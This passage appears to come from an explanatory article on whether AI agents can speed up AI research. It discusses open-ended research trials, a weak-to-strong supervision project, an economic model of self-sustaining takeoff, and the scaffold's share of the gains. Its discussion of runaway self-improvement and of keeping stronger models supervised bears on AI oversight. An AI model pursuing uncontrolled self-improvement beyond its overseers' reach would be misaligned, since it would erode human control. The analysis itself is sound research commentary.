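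At both companies, people still choose most problems. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Most of these users were not AI researchers, but the division of labour is the same.

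### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can carry out a whole research project. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One was about the personas of language models and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the tables given to a model no longer resemble its training data. The original authors graded the results.

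Claude Opus 4.8, running in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw, worked on each question for up to six days. It had web access, computing power for experiments and $3,000 for model calls. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a full paper on each question. The only error the agents could not resolve was a bug in OpenClaw, which people had to fix. Most of the colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on such errors.

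The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. In the persona project, the agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, decided that no suitable detector could exist, and used the remaining time to write a paper arguing this. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model calls.

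The agents had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as Kirgis and colleagues did. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until little of interest was left. The reviewer's verdict was apparently right, but it didn't help because the agents never started again with a better idea. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right.

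This is a small study with a demanding standard. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. The core team also says it considers runaway self-improvement unlikely in the near future, which may have affected the design. But neither paper was borderline, and the reviewers' complaints about the experiments were specific.

A project Anthropic ran in April 2026 had a very different result. Agents tried to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring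 rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells. With a score to improve, these agents could use hundreds of hours productively, whereas Kirgis's agents stopped early with money left.

How much this matters for takeoff depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental. Developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. If so, agents that can only do well-specified work could still speed up most of the process. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work in leading laboratories is open-ended. Someone still has to decide which of the many possible fixes deserve a large training run, and that decision comes up more often when agents work faster.

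### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how strongly AI progress feeds further progress. They asked whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed constant. In their model, it would if the product of three quantities exceeded 1: the return to research, the effect of better models on research effort, and the effect of more efficient algorithms on model ability.

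They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the first quantity they used 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. Past data put the third at about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The condition is then

$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon > 0.15,$$

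where $\varepsilon$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. In other words, if efficiency doubles, the resulting 4.5 points have to double research effort for the next doubling to come as quickly.

For the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from a time when there was no clear evidence of any gain, so

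$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09.$$

At this rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%. The loop speeds up research, but not enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. Reaching the threshold would require a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

The true value of $\varepsilon$ is probably lower than 0.09, because the estimate uses a self-reported gain that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high and treats productivity on engineering tasks as all of research effort. But the estimate is also an average over more than a year in which models became much more useful, so the current value could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, $\varepsilon$ would now be about 0.15, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think $\varepsilon$ is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration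 in the near future.

A limited supply of chips may prevent a takeoff even if $\varepsilon$ passes the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how far better researchers can make up for fewer experiments. There is also evidence that past algorithmic improvements have helped most in very large training runs. If that continues, better algorithms would stop yielding gains once the stock of chips stopped growing.

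Scaffolds are most relevant to the part of the model that covers short spurts of growth. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to verify, such as better elicitation. Suppose a laboratory's computing costs are split equally between two necessary processes, and agents can improve only one of them. Even unlimited improvement in that process would only double overall efficiency, and growth would then fall back until agents learned to improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow ability, such as optimising code, from broad ability in the wider economy. Agents could speed up progress in the first for a while without much effect on the second.

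### The scaffold's share

None of the companies' automation figures separates the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. Anthropic's record of code per engineer offers a hint, because output rose in two stages. It was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when the scaffold changed so that Claude could run code itself instead of suggesting code for people to paste. The climb got steeper in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer, which Anthropic attributes to the models.

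But Claude Code appeared alongside a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even the first increase has two possible causes. SWE-agent had already let GPT-4 Turbo run code in 2024, and output per engineer at Anthropic didn't rise that year. The loop probably needed a better model to be useful for daily work. METR found that Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no clear advantage over a simple loop, so most of the scaffold's contribution probably came from having a loop at all.

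The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues has the same problem, because it credits the whole fourfold gain to better models. If Claude Code and the tools around it had contributed a factor of 1.5, better models would account for a factor of about 2.7, and $\varepsilon$ would fall from 0.09 to 0.06. The feedback from models alone would then be weaker than estimated, unless better models also produce better scaffolds.

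Two of Anthropic's internal tests are more informative about the model. In one, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic ran the same test each time, so if the scaffold also stayed the same, the improvement came from the models. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and it doesn't carry over to real training runs.

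The other test measured judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, compared the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. A scaffold contributes little in this test, because the model only has to read the record and propose a step.

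Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve's parts separately on two mathematical problems. Results got worse when it removed the evolutionary loop and when it used only a small model, so both the scaffold and the model mattered, at least for problems with an automatic score. Google DeepMind did not report the same comparison for the improvements to Gemini's training.

Kirgis and colleagues also looked for signs that the scaffold was limiting their agents' performance. They repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and the new agent showed nearly all of the same faults. It found a better, real-world dataset, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for the final experiments and the paper. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, the repeat can't separate their effects, but it makes it less likely that the faults were caused by something specific to OpenClaw.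 Before the main runs, the researchers had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using records of the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on single incidents, and none seemed to address the underlying problems.

A laboratory could measure directly how much the scaffold speeds up research by randomly assigning some research teams the newest model in a plain loop and others the same model in its best scaffold. It would need to compare how long the teams' projects took and how good the results were, because counts of code or agent-hours don't reflect bottlenecks in review and experiments. If the better scaffold does help, the trial would slow some teams down for months, which is a serious drawback for a company competing with others.
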